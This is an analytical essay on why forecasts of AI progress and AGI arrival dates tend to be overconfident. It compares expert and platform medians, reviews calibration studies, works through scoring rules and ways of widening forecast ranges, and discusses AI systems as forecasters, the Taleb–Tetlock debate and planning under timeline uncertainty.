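Suppose one expert expects AGI in 2035 and another in 2055, each with a standard deviation of eight years. Both dates are ten years from their midpoint, so their average squared error will be at least 100, even if AGI arrives in 2045. Each expert expects a squared error of only 64, so as a pair they are too confident no matter when AGI arrives.

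Murphy and colleagues split the variation in LEAP's early forecasts this way and found that 49% came from experts' own uncertainty and 51% from disagreement between them. By the formula, the experts' ranges would be about wide enough only if their average forecast were almost exactly right every time. If the average's squared error were half as large as the disagreement, and errors were roughly normal, the experts' 90% intervals would contain about 81% of outcomes. If it were as large as the disagreement, they would contain about 75%.

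This suggests moderate overconfidence but doesn't measure it precisely. The researchers had to infer each expert's full distribution from a few percentiles. A few extreme answers or different interpretations of a question can also inflate the disagreement. The 49% is an overall figure for many kinds of question, none of which asked for an AGI date.

For AGI dates, the institute has published the median expert's range but not the spread between experts, so the two can't yet be compared. Forecasts can differ widely and still pass the test. Kokotajlo's median of four years and Ord's of 12 each fall inside the other's 80% interval.

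### Current medians and their conditions

| Forecast | What has to happen | Median |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, April–May 2026 | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 |
| LEAP superforecasters, April–May 2026 | Same | 2047, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, latest survey | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes the "weakly general" tests | August 2028 |
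| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes harder tests, including robotics | October 2032 |

LEAP defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The system must cost no more than five times as much as human labour. A footnote in the Forecasting Research Institute's summary describes a different standard, beating top human performance on the vast majority of such tasks. Panelists are also forecasting when most of the panel will agree that AGI exists, which could be some time after it first exists.

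Definitions explain some of the differences between the medians. Metaculus needs criteria that someone can check, and Sarma and colleagues think such narrow targets are easier to reach, which makes Metaculus's dates earlier. But the AI Impacts median is eight years earlier than LEAP's, even though the AI Impacts definition includes physical tasks and is in most ways harder to meet. The two groups seem to differ in their expectations as well as their definitions.

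LEAP's median date of 2050 is also conditional on the panel recognising AGI before 2100. The median expert gives that an 80% chance and, if it happens, a 25% chance that it happens by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying the conditional chances by 80% gives overall chances of roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts the overall median at about 2057. These results are approximate because the medians may come from different experts.

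## Which explanation fits the misses

The questions that have closed give some evidence about why forecasters miss. There are five plausible explanations, each with its own pattern of misses:

| Explanation | Pattern it predicts |
|---|---|
| Forecasters leave out layers of uncertainty | Misses on both sides, more frequent the further ahead they look |
| AI progress has fat tails | Most results well inside the range, with a rare enormous miss |
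| Forecasters are biased | Misses on the same side again and again |
| People habitually state narrow ranges | Too many misses on any subject, AI or not |
| The survey or platform is faulty | Misses on questions with a known defect, such as a capped spread, an out-of-date figure or unclear wording |

More than one of these explanations can be true, and the habit of stating narrow ranges may even be why forecasters leave out layers of uncertainty. But the two differ in how often forecasts should miss as they reach further ahead. Forecasters whose ranges are always half as wide as they should be will miss as often at one year as at five, while those who forget that their estimate of a trend's rate may be wrong will miss more often at five.

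### Narrow ranges on ordinary questions

Soll and Klayman (2004), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, asked people for ranges on questions such as the year of the first hot-air balloon flight. Some of the overconfidence came from people setting their ranges inconsistently, but most of it came from ranges that were generally too narrow, sometimes only 40% as wide as needed. If errors are normally distributed, a 90% interval that narrow contains the answer 49% of the time, which is close to the coverage in the trivia studies that Moore and Healy review.

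Experiments by Soll and colleagues on commuting times, incomes and similar quantities help to explain the narrowness. In one, 960 people who had passed a short arithmetic test answered one of two questions. For commuting times, half estimated what share of a city's workers fell in the most common band, whichever band that was. Their answers across all topics averaged 42%, close to the true figure of 41%. The other half picked the band they thought was most common and estimated the chance that a randomly chosen worker was in it. Their answers averaged 41%, but the bands they picked contained only 28%.

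The second group's answers should have been clearly lower than the first group's, because its members might have picked the wrong band. People who said they weren't confident in their pick gave lower answers, but those who were very confident gave higher answers than the first group. This is a mistake, because being sure which band is largest doesn't increase the number of people in it. The researchers think that people roughly average the two kinds of uncertainty when they should add them.

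Hints made little difference to the width of people's distributions. When the researchers told some people the true median, their distributions were better centred but no narrower. In another experiment, the researchers gave people the most common band for three questions but not for the next three, and people didn't widen their distributions when they lost the hint. These people weren't forecasting AI, but they made the same mistake as a forecaster who leaves out a layer of uncertainty.

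*The case for overconfidence is overstated* defends narrow ranges as a reasonable trade of accuracy for information. For example, a dinner guest says he will arrive at "5:30ish" because "between 5 and 8" would be useless to the host. A reader replied that this doesn't excuse a narrow range when a researcher has asked for a 90% range. The reply seems right for the experiments, especially as Soll and colleagues paid people more for accurate answers. But the defence may apply to people who publish AI forecasts, because their readers would also find a very wide range useless.

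### Training and feedback

Training helps people who assign probabilities to a list of possible outcomes. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analysed nearly 500,000 forecasts by 2,860 people on 344 questions, such as who would win an election in Taiwan. On average the forecasters were 65.4% sure of the outcome they thought most likely, and they were right 63.3% of the time. They did worse when they were completely certain, as those forecasts came true only 84% of the time.

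The researchers had randomly assigned some people to an hour of online training, which warned against overconfidence and taught them to ask how often similar events had happened before. Among people who worked alone, the gap between confidence and accuracy was 4.3 points without training and 2.0 with it. Among people in teams, it was 2.8 without training and 0.7 with it. The benefit lasted through the following year. But extra years in the tournament did not improve calibration, even though forecasters regularly saw their scores.

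These participants didn't have to set the ends of a range. Soll and Klayman found much less overconfidence when people chose between two answers than when they gave ranges, so an hour's training might help less when someone forecasts a range for next year's best benchmark score.

Economists are a closer comparison, because they forecast numbers and get regular feedback. *Overprecision in the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, a study described in The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024), covered 16,559 forecasts made since 1968. The economists were 53% confident on average and right 23% of the time. When they were 100% confident, they were right about two-thirds of the time.

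*Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (2024), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, reached a milder conclusion from the same survey. It compared the economists' squared errors with the variance they had stated for growth and inflation between 1982 and 2022. For forecasts one to two years ahead, the squared errors were two to four times the stated variance. If the errors were normally distributed, 90% intervals would contain 59% to 76% of results. For forecasts less than a year ahead, the economists were underconfident.

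The two studies are hard to reconcile for short-term forecasts. Survey respondents give probabilities in broad bands, and the Fed study's author says the method used to turn these into a full distribution makes a big difference. His own estimates are also imprecise. The overconfidence about growth was statistically clear only for forecasts more than six quarters ahead, and the inflation results were compatible with good calibration however far ahead the forecasts looked.

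General experience doesn't seem to correct overconfidence. Prims and Moore (2017), in *Overconfidence over the lifespan*, found that older people were no better calibrated than younger people. Older people were also more certain of their judgments, except when they stated intervals.

Changing how the question is asked may help more. Overcoming Bias' *How To Survey Confidence* quotes a study in which experts gave a low value, a high value and a best guess, then said how confident they were in the range. Their 80% intervals contained the answer 68.1% of the time, much better than in earlier studies. Hu and Simmons (2019) cite research in which asking for a whole distribution reduced overconfidence and sometimes removed it. But the economists, the commuting-time participants and Hypermind's AI forecasters all gave whole distributions, and many of those were still too narrow.

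### What the AI record fits

Bias is the best explanation for the language-model misses of 2022 and 2023. All three Hypermind forecasts that missed were too low, as were both groups' medians on the four AI outcomes in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament. But in the same years, forecasters overestimated robustness, computing hardware and numbers of research papers. Planned Obsolescence describes a similar split in a 2016 survey of machine-learning experts. The experts were fairly well calibrated overall, but they overestimated progress in games and robotics and underestimated progress in language, including programming. Experts surveyed in 2022 thought it would be years before AI could write a high-school history essay, but it could do so within months.

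The bias therefore depended on the subject, and it didn't last. By 2025 the median benchmark forecasts were close to the results, with errors in both directions. A forecaster who had concluded from 2022 that AI always beats expectations, and raised every median, would have had larger errors on public concern and SWE-bench Verified. The same change would have improved the revenue forecast, where the median was still much too low.

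Biases that differ by subject can also look like overly narrow ranges. Suppose a forecaster's centre is 1.5 standard deviations too low on half his subjects and 1.5 too high on the rest. His 90% intervals will contain only 56% of the results, with the misses split evenly between high and low. Telling this apart from overconfidence requires checking each subject separately, and most AI datasets are too small for that.

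The habit of stating narrow ranges can explain the misses in both directions on Metaculus without any special feature of AI. Only two of 16 numerical results there fell in the middle half of the forecast. If the forecasts were 40% as wide as they should have been, like the narrowest ranges in Soll and Klayman's experiments, an average of 3.4 results would fall in the middle half, and two or fewer would do so about 31% of the time.

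The habit of halving one's ranges fits AI Digest's 2025 survey less well. Respondents' 80% intervals contained the result 77% of the time, which would not happen if everyone halved their ranges.

Fat tails are a poor explanation for frequent misses. Uncertainty about the spread alone hardly changes the coverage of a 90% interval, and it should put more results near the centre. In the earlier example with five layers at e = 0.5, about 71% of results would land in the middle half of the forecast, compared with 12.5% on Metaculus. About 30% of the forecasts in Open Philanthropy's set also scored worse than a uniform forecast over the question's whole range, which is too many for rare events to explain.

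The 2022 MATH result is a better candidate. According to Planned Obsolescence, Hypermind's forecasters thought a score above 20% was extremely unlikely. If 20% was the top of their 90% interval, making the upper half of that interval 2.5 times as wide would have raised the top to only about 31%. The actual score was 50.3%. Ordinary narrowness can't account for a miss that large. Either the centre of the forecast was badly wrong or benchmark scores sometimes jump further than a bell curve allows for, and a single case can't show which.

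Faults in surveys and platforms explain parts of several misses. Hypermind's cap on the spread may have made some intervals too narrow to include the MMLU result, and AI Digest's outdated starting figure accounts for about half of its revenue error. Results on a few Metaculus questions fell below expectations because nobody had tried the task, or because a system had met the technical standard but its developers hadn't submitted the result to a journal. But the cap can't explain the MATH miss, because the MATH result also surprised Samotsvety's forecasters, who had no cap.

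Leaving out layers fits the two-sided misses as well as the habit does. Unlike the habit, it also predicts that coverage gets worse the further ahead people forecast. The economists' forecasts give this some support, and the AI evidence points the same way but is weak. AI Digest's respondents had much better coverage a year ahead than Carlini's readers can reach on his longer-range programming question, but the two groups were different people answering different questions.

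### How many independent tests there are

The four AI outcomes in the 2022 tournament all depended on better language models, so they count as fewer than four separate tests. If n results have the same variance σ², and each pair has correlation r, the variance of their average is

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The average of m independent results has a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent results that would be just as informative about the average:

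m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With r = 0.7, four questions count as about 1.3. Nobody has measured the correlation between these questions, so 0.7 is only an illustration, but the number of independent tests falls quickly even when r is much lower:

| Questions | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.1 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| 16 | 6.4 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| 64 | 8.8 | 3.2 | 1.4 |

No matter how many questions there are, they count as at most 1/r independent ones. At r = 0.7 the limit is 1.43, so another dozen language benchmarks from the same year would add almost no information. A benchmark from a different year or field would add much more.

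If the errors are correlated, four outcomes out of four beating the medians is weaker evidence of bias. With accurate medians and independent errors, the chance of that happening is one in 16. If the errors are normal with a correlation of 0.7, it is about 27%. The superforecasters' low probabilities are still evidence against them.

Shared causes weaken the evidence that ranges were too narrow less than they weaken the evidence of bias. A shared cause tends to push results in the same direction, but whether a result lands in the middle half of its forecast depends on the size of the error, not its direction. If errors are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.3 between questions, the correlation between landing in the middle half on one question and on another is only about 0.03. The 16 Metaculus questions would then count as about three independent tests of bias, but between ten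 and eleven independent tests of range width. With ten independent questions, a calibrated forecaster would have at most one result in the middle half only about 1% of the time.

That calculation would be too generous if a turbulent period made all the errors large at once. The 16 questions covered subjects as different as paper counts and the price of graphics chips, which makes a single cause less likely but doesn't rule it out.

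### Who chose the questions and who answered

The US intelligence agency that ran the geopolitical tournament left out questions as too easy if it thought the probability was below 10% or above 90%. Overconfidence tends to be greatest on hard questions, so selecting questions this way should make forecasters look more overconfident than they would on typical questions.

Large misses on a new benchmark are almost bound to be underestimates, even if forecasters have no general tendency to underestimate AI. Researchers design new benchmarks to be hard for current systems, so scores start low, and a record score never falls. The record score on the MATH benchmark was about 7% when Hypermind's forecasters began, so the result could exceed their forecast by more than 80 points but fall short of it by only about six.

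The forecasters are self-selected too, since Carlini's readers and AI Digest's respondents were volunteers. Many people who forecast AI also know each other's work, and a hundred forecasters who read the same blogs provide much less information than a hundred independent ones.

Discussion can make this worse. In the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters ended up predicting that the most expensive AI training run in 2030 would cost roughly $100 million to $180 million. Planned Obsolescence called this far too low and forecast a run costing more than $1 billion by 2025. A reader who checked the details found that the experts had started with much higher forecasts than the superforecasters and lowered them after the two groups talked. Their final agreement was therefore not independent confirmation of the figure.

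### How much to attribute to layered uncertainty

Layered uncertainty probably explains a good part of the two-sided misses, but the AI record isn't enough to distinguish it from the general habit of stating narrow ranges. The commuting-time experiments suggest that the two are often the same mistake. Forecasters can see what they have left out by thinking in layers, but the habit seems enough to explain why they left it out.

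Bias is the remaining explanation for much of the 2022 and 2023 error in language-model forecasts, perhaps along with one real jump in performance on MATH. The 2025 survey leaves less to explain because its forecast ranges contained the outcomes fairly often, except for revenue. But it looked only one year ahead, and the explanations are hardest to tell apart over that horizon.

The table shows what would happen to 90% intervals under four explanations. In the first three rows, the stated variance grows in proportion to time, as it would if each year added an independent error. The omitted layer is uncertainty about the yearly rate. Its variance grows with the square of time and equals the stated variance at one year. The bias is a fixed error in the yearly rate, equal to one stated standard deviation at one year. The habit makes every range 71% as wide as it should be. The fat-tailed case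 uses the five layers at e = 0.5.

| Explanation | 3 months | 1 year | 2 years | 5 years | Side of the misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted doubt about the rate | 86% | 76% | 66% | 50% | Both |
| Bias in the rate | 86% | 74% | 59% | 28% | Nearly all one side |
| Habit of narrow ranges | 76% | 76% | 76% | 76% | Both |
| Fat tails, right spread on average | 88% | 88% | 88% | 88% | Both, with a few enormous |

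At one year, coverage is almost the same under the first three explanations. Bias would show up in the direction of the misses, but distinguishing an omitted layer from the habit requires forecasts of the same quantity over several time horizons. At five years, coverage would be 50% with an omitted layer and 76% with the habit.

The best test would have the same people forecast the same quantities three months, one year, two years and five years ahead, for both AI and other subjects. If coverage fell at longer horizons and the misses went both ways, omitted layers would be the better explanation. Equally poor coverage at every horizon and on every subject would favour the habit. The other subjects would need trends about as uncertain as AI's, because a forecaster who ignores uncertainty about rates will still do well if the rate hardly changes.

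Including different subjects would also help with the problem of shared causes, since a new language model can't change the price of hydrogen or the number of air passengers. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel could provide part of this test because it surveys the same people repeatedly. Once the 2030 questions in the Institute's 2022 tournament resolve, they could show whether forecasters' ranges contained the outcome less often at eight years than at two, both on AI and on other subjects.

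## How wide a forecast should be

In an essay for Forethought, Toby Ord argues that forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive should span a wide range of dates, mainly because informed people still disagree. A forecaster who gives a narrow range must believe that equally informed peers are very unlikely to see things more clearly, but Ord reckons they do so half the time. Many of those peers also work in other fields and bring evidence and rules of thumb that no single person can judge well.

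Ord adds that many experts already give wide ranges. In 2023 Daniel Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, each forecast when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but their distributions overlapped a lot. In Epoch AI's summary of leading forecasts from the same year, every 80% interval is at least 50 years wide. Ord thinks mixing the three experts' distributions would be a reasonable approach.

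### Narrower views and objections

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has been much more definite. In a February 2025 statement on Anthropic's website, he predicted that AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" would arrive possibly by 2026 or 2027 and "almost certainly no later than 2030".

A year later, Amodei gave a wider range in the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026). His hunch was still 2026 or 2027, give or take a year or two, but he put the chance within ten years at 90%. He left about 5% for shocks such as an invasion of Taiwan and another 5% for work that is hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars. If "almost certainly" in his earlier forecast meant 95%, he had been more confident about 2030 than he now was about 2036. He called the ten-year claim the weaker of his two claims, and still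 found it hard to imagine that AI revenue wouldn't reach trillions of dollars before 2030.

Amodei's defenders could reply to Ord that peers aren't equally reliable. Amodei sees unreleased systems, and by his own account progress has matched his expectations to within a year or two. But he also has a commercial stake in the answer, and unequal weights narrow the range less than one might expect. If two experts' medians are 20 years apart and a forecaster gives one of them weight w, their disagreement contributes a variance of

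w(1 − w) × 20²

If two experts give dates for AGI that are 20 years apart, weighting them equally produces a standard deviation of 10 years. Giving one expert four times the weight of the other lowers it only to 8 years, and lowering it to 4.4 takes weights of 95% and 5%. Nobody has a record on AGI dates that would justify such unequal weights, and records on short-range questions have been little help.

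A wide range can also hide a lack of analysis. Someone who has studied chips, algorithms and investment might give the same 80% interval as someone who guessed. One way to tell them apart is to ask what would change their forecasts. The first person should be able to say how far their median would move if, for example, the time horizon stopped growing for a year. Ord himself warns officials not to treat a wide range as permission to believe whichever date suits them. He compares this to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't.

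Wide forecasts are hard to test, too. Suppose one forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving next year and another gives it 1%. If it doesn't arrive, the evidence favours the second forecaster by only 0.99 to 0.90, or 1.1 to 1. If both repeated their forecasts every year, it would take about 30 years without AGI for the evidence to favour the second by 20 to 1. This is a drawback of forecasting distant events, but being easier to test doesn't make a narrow range more accurate. Forecasters can get quicker feedback by adding short-range forecasts of milestones they expect along the way.

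### What the wrong width costs

The log score gives one measure of how much a forecaster loses by choosing the wrong width. Suppose the outcome is normal, the forecaster has the right centre, and his stated standard deviation is k times the true one. His expected log score is then worse than the best possible by

ln k + 1/(2k²) − 1/2

A forecaster whose 90% intervals contain only half the outcomes has a spread about 2.44 times too narrow, which lowers his log score by 1.58 nats per question (a nat is the unit of the log score when the logarithm is natural). A spread too wide by the same factor lowers it by 0.48 nats.

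| Error in the stated spread | Cost if too narrow | Cost if too wide |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 0.06 nats | 0.04 nats |
| 2 times | 0.81 nats | 0.32 nats |
| 2.44 times | 1.58 nats | 0.48 nats |
| 5 times | 10.39 nats | 1.13 nats |

A shortfall of 1.58 nats means the forecaster typically gives the outcome about a fifth of the probability density he should. With a shortfall of 0.48 nats, he gives it about 62% of the density he should.

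A forecaster who isn't sure of the true spread should therefore lean towards the larger values. If the true standard deviation is equally likely to be 5 or 15 points, the average penalty is 1.45 nats for stating 5 and 0.33 nats for stating 15. The best single normal forecast has a standard deviation of 11.2 points, the square root of the average of the two possible variances, and an average penalty of 0.26 nats.

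But the advantage of a wider forecast depends on the scoring rule. Under the CRPS, which measures errors in the units of the quantity being forecast, a spread 2.44 times too narrow makes the expected score 12% worse, while one 2.44 times too wide makes it 29% worse. The log score is the better guide when an outcome the forecaster nearly ruled out would do a lot of damage, and the CRPS is better when the size of the error matters most.

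### Building a wider range

Suppose the best score on a benchmark is 30 out of 100, and a forecaster wants to predict what it will be at the end of next year. A trend line is a sensible starting point, since individual participants in the 2022 tournament failed to beat one. The line gives 60, and past scores have scattered around it with a standard deviation of 5, so the 90% interval runs from 52 to 68.

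The forecaster then tries other reasonable models. Trend lines with different start years give 52, 60 and 68, each with the same scatter. One way to combine them is to average their quantiles, meaning their 5th percentiles, their medians and so on. This gives 52 to 68 again, as if the three lines had agreed. The alternative is to average the probability that each line gives to every possible score. The disagreement then adds to the spread:

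total variance = average variance of the models + variance of their centres

Here that is 25 + 42.7, so the standard deviation rises from 5 to 8.2 and the 90% interval widens to 47 to 73.

Next, the forecaster compares his past forecasts with the results. Suppose the results of five forecasts made this way landed 0.4, 1.1, 1.9, 0.7 and 2.2 stated standard deviations from their centres. He squares these distances, averages them and takes the square root, which gives 1.4. His errors were about 1.4 times as large as he had allowed for, so he widens his range by that factor, to 41–79. But with only five forecasts, the right factor could easily be anywhere from about 1 to 3, assuming the errors are normal.

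Finally, he reserves 10% of the probability for a failure too rare to have shown up in five forecasts, and spreads that 10% evenly over scores from 30 to 100.

| Forecast | 90% interval | Chance of a score above 85 |
|---|---|---|
| One trend line | 52 to 68 | 1 in 3.5 million |
| Three trend lines, averaging probabilities | 47 to 73 | 1 in 9,000 |
| Stretched by 1.4 for past errors | 41 to 79 | 1 in 120 |
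| 10% reserved for model failure | 40 to 81 | 1 in 35 |

The reserve barely changes the interval, but it limits the penalty for a bad miss. If the models are right, it worsens the log score by at most 0.11 nats, which is −ln(0.9). If the actual score is 90, the log score, where lower is better, is 20.5 for the single trend line and at most 6.6 for the final forecast. Bad misses do happen, and there were some in Open Philanthropy's set of AI questions.

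Judging by their errors in the New York Fed's study, economists forecasting one to two years ahead would have needed to make their ranges 1.4 to 2 times as wide. AI Digest's respondents would hardly have needed to widen theirs. The right factor depends on the forecaster and on how far ahead the forecast looks, so a factor from one kind of question is not a reliable guide to another.

Combining forecasts helps as long as the added ones are good. Of the AI systems that won prizes in a Metaculus contest in autumn 2025, 86% averaged several forecasts for each question. But *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in a later contest, a team of the ten best systems nearly matched Metaculus's professional forecasters, while a team of all 274 did far worse. Among the autumn winners, systems that limited how close their probabilities could get to 0% or 100% also tended to score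 higher. Those limits work much like reserving some probability for model failure, though the correlation doesn't prove that they caused the better scores.

One reason to average probabilities is the mathematical guarantee that, whatever the outcome, the averaged forecast's log score will be at least as good as the average of the individual forecasts' log scores. Averaging quantiles doesn't guarantee this.

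However, averaging forecasters' probabilities can make a range too wide. Let V be the average variance that the forecasters state, and D the variance between their central estimates. If each forecaster is calibrated, their squared errors average V. The squared error of the group's average forecast is then V − D, by the formula for group errors in the section on AGI dates. But averaging their probabilities gives a variance of V + D, because it adds their disagreement to individual ranges that already allowed for it.

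Averaging probabilities works best when forecasters are overconfident and tend to make the same mistakes. In the early forecasts by the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, the average variance of the individual forecasts (V) was about equal to the variance between their central estimates (D). In that case, averaging probabilities gives the right width if the squared error of the panel's average forecast is about twice D, and averaging quantiles gives the right width if the squared error is about equal to D. For next year's benchmarks, a group can use its record to see which method fits. For AGI dates there is no record, and forecasters may well share blind spots, so averaging probabilities is the safer choice. Ord's mixture of three experts also averages probabilities.

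### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems can forecast far more questions than people have time for, which would give them the long record of errors that human forecasters of AI lack. But they have calibration problems too. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026.

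The models were often good at picking the method behind an advance from four options. The best, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, was right 79% of the time on advances made after its training data ended. They were poor at judging whether a claimed advance would happen at all. No model got more than 53% of these yes-or-no questions right, and always answering "no" would have scored 57%.

All six models were overconfident on the yes-or-no questions, with an average gap of 16 to 31 percentage points between how sure they were and how often they were right. On the multiple-choice questions, only GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 were well calibrated.

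All the models also tended to date advances too late, with median errors ranging from four months to more than two years. Part of this probably comes from how the researchers chose the events. They included only advances that had happened by March 2026, which leaves out any that people expected by then but that hadn't arrived. Suppose an advance is equally likely to take any time up to four years, and a forecaster always predicts two. If researchers check only the advances that came within a year, his predictions will look 18 months too late on average, even though they were unbiased.

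Wu and colleagues also give an example that avoids this problem, though it is only one question. In April 2026, when the best score on a computer-use benchmark was 79.6%, they asked the models when it would reach 83%. It did so in May, earlier than every model had predicted.

In the same study, people and OpenAI's GPT-4o saw the same evidence on 100 advances in AI research. People got 73% of the yes-or-no questions right, compared with 52.5% for GPT-4o. But GPT-4o was an old model by then, and some people may have partly remembered the outcomes, although the researchers told them to skip any advance they recognised.

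Statistical recalibration can correct some overconfidence. A common method fits two numbers, a and b, to past forecasts and their outcomes, then adjusts each new probability p:

ln(new p / (1 − new p)) = a + b × ln(p / (1 − p))

If a is 0 and b is 0.6, a forecast of 95% becomes 85%, one of 5% becomes 15%, and one of 50% stays the same. If b is greater than 1, the formula makes forecasts more extreme, which helps a system whose forecasts are too cautious. When Metaculus applied the method to AI systems' forecasts from the first half of 2025, their average Brier score improved by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions and by 0.005 on multiple-choice ones. The gains were statistically clear but small, because recalibration doesn't improve how a system ranks events by likelihood.

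On everyday questions about politics, economics and the news, the best AI systems are now close to the best human forecasters in accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reports that several systems are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. If the leading system, from Cassi AI, were only as accurate as superforecasters, chance would produce a result like the one observed about 41% of the time. However, the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to estimate how they would do on newer questions. It planned a new round for autumn 2026.

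Metaculus runs a cleaner test by asking its professionals and the AI systems to forecast the same new questions. Wilson reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best systems by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 that summer. The summer gap was far too small to distinguish from luck, though four of the ten professionals individually finished ahead of every system.

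Other reports make stronger claims for AI forecasters. In September, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting contest, for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). Robert de Neufville, a forecaster, wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he says they are now close, though by then he was working with a company that builds AI forecasters. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) claims that AI now equals or beats top human forecasters on traditional questions.

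These claims conflict less than they seem to, because the remaining gap is smaller than the noise in any one contest. But they are little help in judging whether an AI system's range for AGI would be wide enough, because ForecastBench has only yes-or-no questions. The institute planned to add questions about ranges in autumn 2026. About a year before the Astral Codex Ten post, it tested conditional forecasts (what would happen if some other event occurred), and AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. Forecasts of AI's effects are often conditional, such as how fast the economy would grow if AI progress were rapid.

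### Taleb and Tetlock on extreme events

A forecaster who is perfectly calibrated on yes-or-no questions may still badly misjudge how much damage an extreme event would do. Nassim Taleb has argued about this for years with Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research identified the superforecasters, though they initially agreed. Taleb and Tetlock (2013), in *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure*, warned against confusing bets that have a yes-or-no payoff with real losses, which vary in size.

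Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, puts numbers on the difference. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a disaster costs more than $1 billion. Multiplying the two gives an expected loss of $10 million, but this treats every such disaster as if it cost exactly $1 billion. If losses have a power-law tail with exponent a, the correct figure is larger by a factor of

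a / (a − 1)

The expected loss is $20 million with a = 2, $77 million with a = 1.15, and infinite with a at or below 1. If losses followed a normal distribution and the threshold were four standard deviations above the mean, the correction would be only about 6%.

In *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (2020), Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo took this argument further during the COVID-19 pandemic. They estimated that pandemic deaths have a tail exponent below 1, which means there is no finite average to forecast. For safety, they would treat anything with an exponent of 2.5 or less as unforecastable in practice. They called superforecasting a "masquerade" because it uses tournaments to assess extreme risks. Cirillo repeats the advice about exponents in his section of the review *Forecasting* (2020).

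They also show how ordinary growth can produce such tails. If a quantity grows exponentially, a modest error in the growth rate becomes a huge error in the result. When the total growth r follows an exponential distribution with rate λ, the chance that the quantity multiplies by more than x is

P(eʳ > x) = x^(−λ)

This is a power law, even though r itself rarely takes extreme values. An AI company's revenue could behave this way for a while, although the size of the economy eventually limits it.

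Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, in *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022), reply that the tournaments were meant to help intelligence analysts with questions that would soon have an answer, mostly about events with a probability between 10% and 90%, and were never meant to measure extreme risks. They concede that the benefit of their training probably falls towards zero as events get rarer, but nobody knows how quickly.

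Tetlock and colleagues also point to a weakness in Taleb's position. He and his co-authors want strong precautions against risks that could ruin a whole society, but they accept that some claims of such risk are frivolous. Deciding which claims to ignore requires at least a rough judgment of probability, and better forecasters can make that judgment with fewer false alarms. In Tetlock and colleagues' illustration, a superforecaster and an ordinary forecaster both catch 84% of real threats, but the superforecaster raises a false alarm in 50% of the other cases and the ordinary forecaster in 67%.

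Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023) reply in *The Probability Conflation* that a small error in a probability can mean an unlimited error in the size of the event. If losses follow a power law with an exponent of 1 and there is a 1% chance of losing more than $1 billion, there is a 0.1% chance of losing more than $10 billion. A forecaster who confuses the two probabilities is off by less than one percentage point but misjudges the loss by a factor of ten. They also ask whether raising the estimated chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would change any decision. Tetlock and colleagues had picked a more favourable example, in which a president raises his estimate of the chance of a pandemic from 1% to 10%.

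Raising a probability from 15% to 17% or from 1% to 10% can matter, depending on the cost of acting. If a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss of L, it is worth taking when the probability of that loss is above C/L. The first change matters only if C/L falls between 15% and 17%, while the second would change many more decisions.

Tetlock's methods suit questions about AI such as whether a system will pass some test by the end of 2027. Taleb's objection applies to questions about how much damage AI might do or how much wealth it might create. But he estimates tail exponents from the record of past pandemics and wars, and there is no comparable record of AI disasters.

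A forecaster can still state his assumptions about the tail by giving probabilities for several sizes of loss. If he gives a 1% chance of losses above $1 billion and a 0.1% chance of losses above $10 billion, he is assuming a tail exponent of 1. If the second figure is 0.01%, he is assuming an exponent of 2. Tetlock and colleagues agree that extreme risks call for full distributions of this kind and for scoring rules such as the log score.

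### Planning for early and late arrival

Ord thinks governments and researchers can't wait for the uncertainty to clear up, because it probably won't until transformative AI is nearly here. He recommends that they prepare somewhat more for an early arrival than its probability alone would justify, since the world would be least ready then. He thinks most governments and universities prepare too little for this possibility. People who already work on AI risk may prepare for it so much that they are betting on an early date when they only mean to insure against one.

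Ord therefore wants that community to keep doing some work that pays off late, such as founding a research field, training students or writing a book. A book takes about five years to have an effect, and Ord gives transformative AI about a 20% chance of arriving sooner. The book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have, so it beats work that pays off at once if it would do more than about 1.25 times as much good. Someone certain that transformative AI will arrive within three years would give the book no value.

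The same project is harder to justify for a forecaster with earlier dates. A lognormal fitted to Kokotajlo's median and early bound gives about a 42% chance that the wait is longer than five years, so the book would have to do about 2.4 times as much good as immediate work. This is possible, since Ord notes that a person's best option is often several times better than the next best. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for AI.

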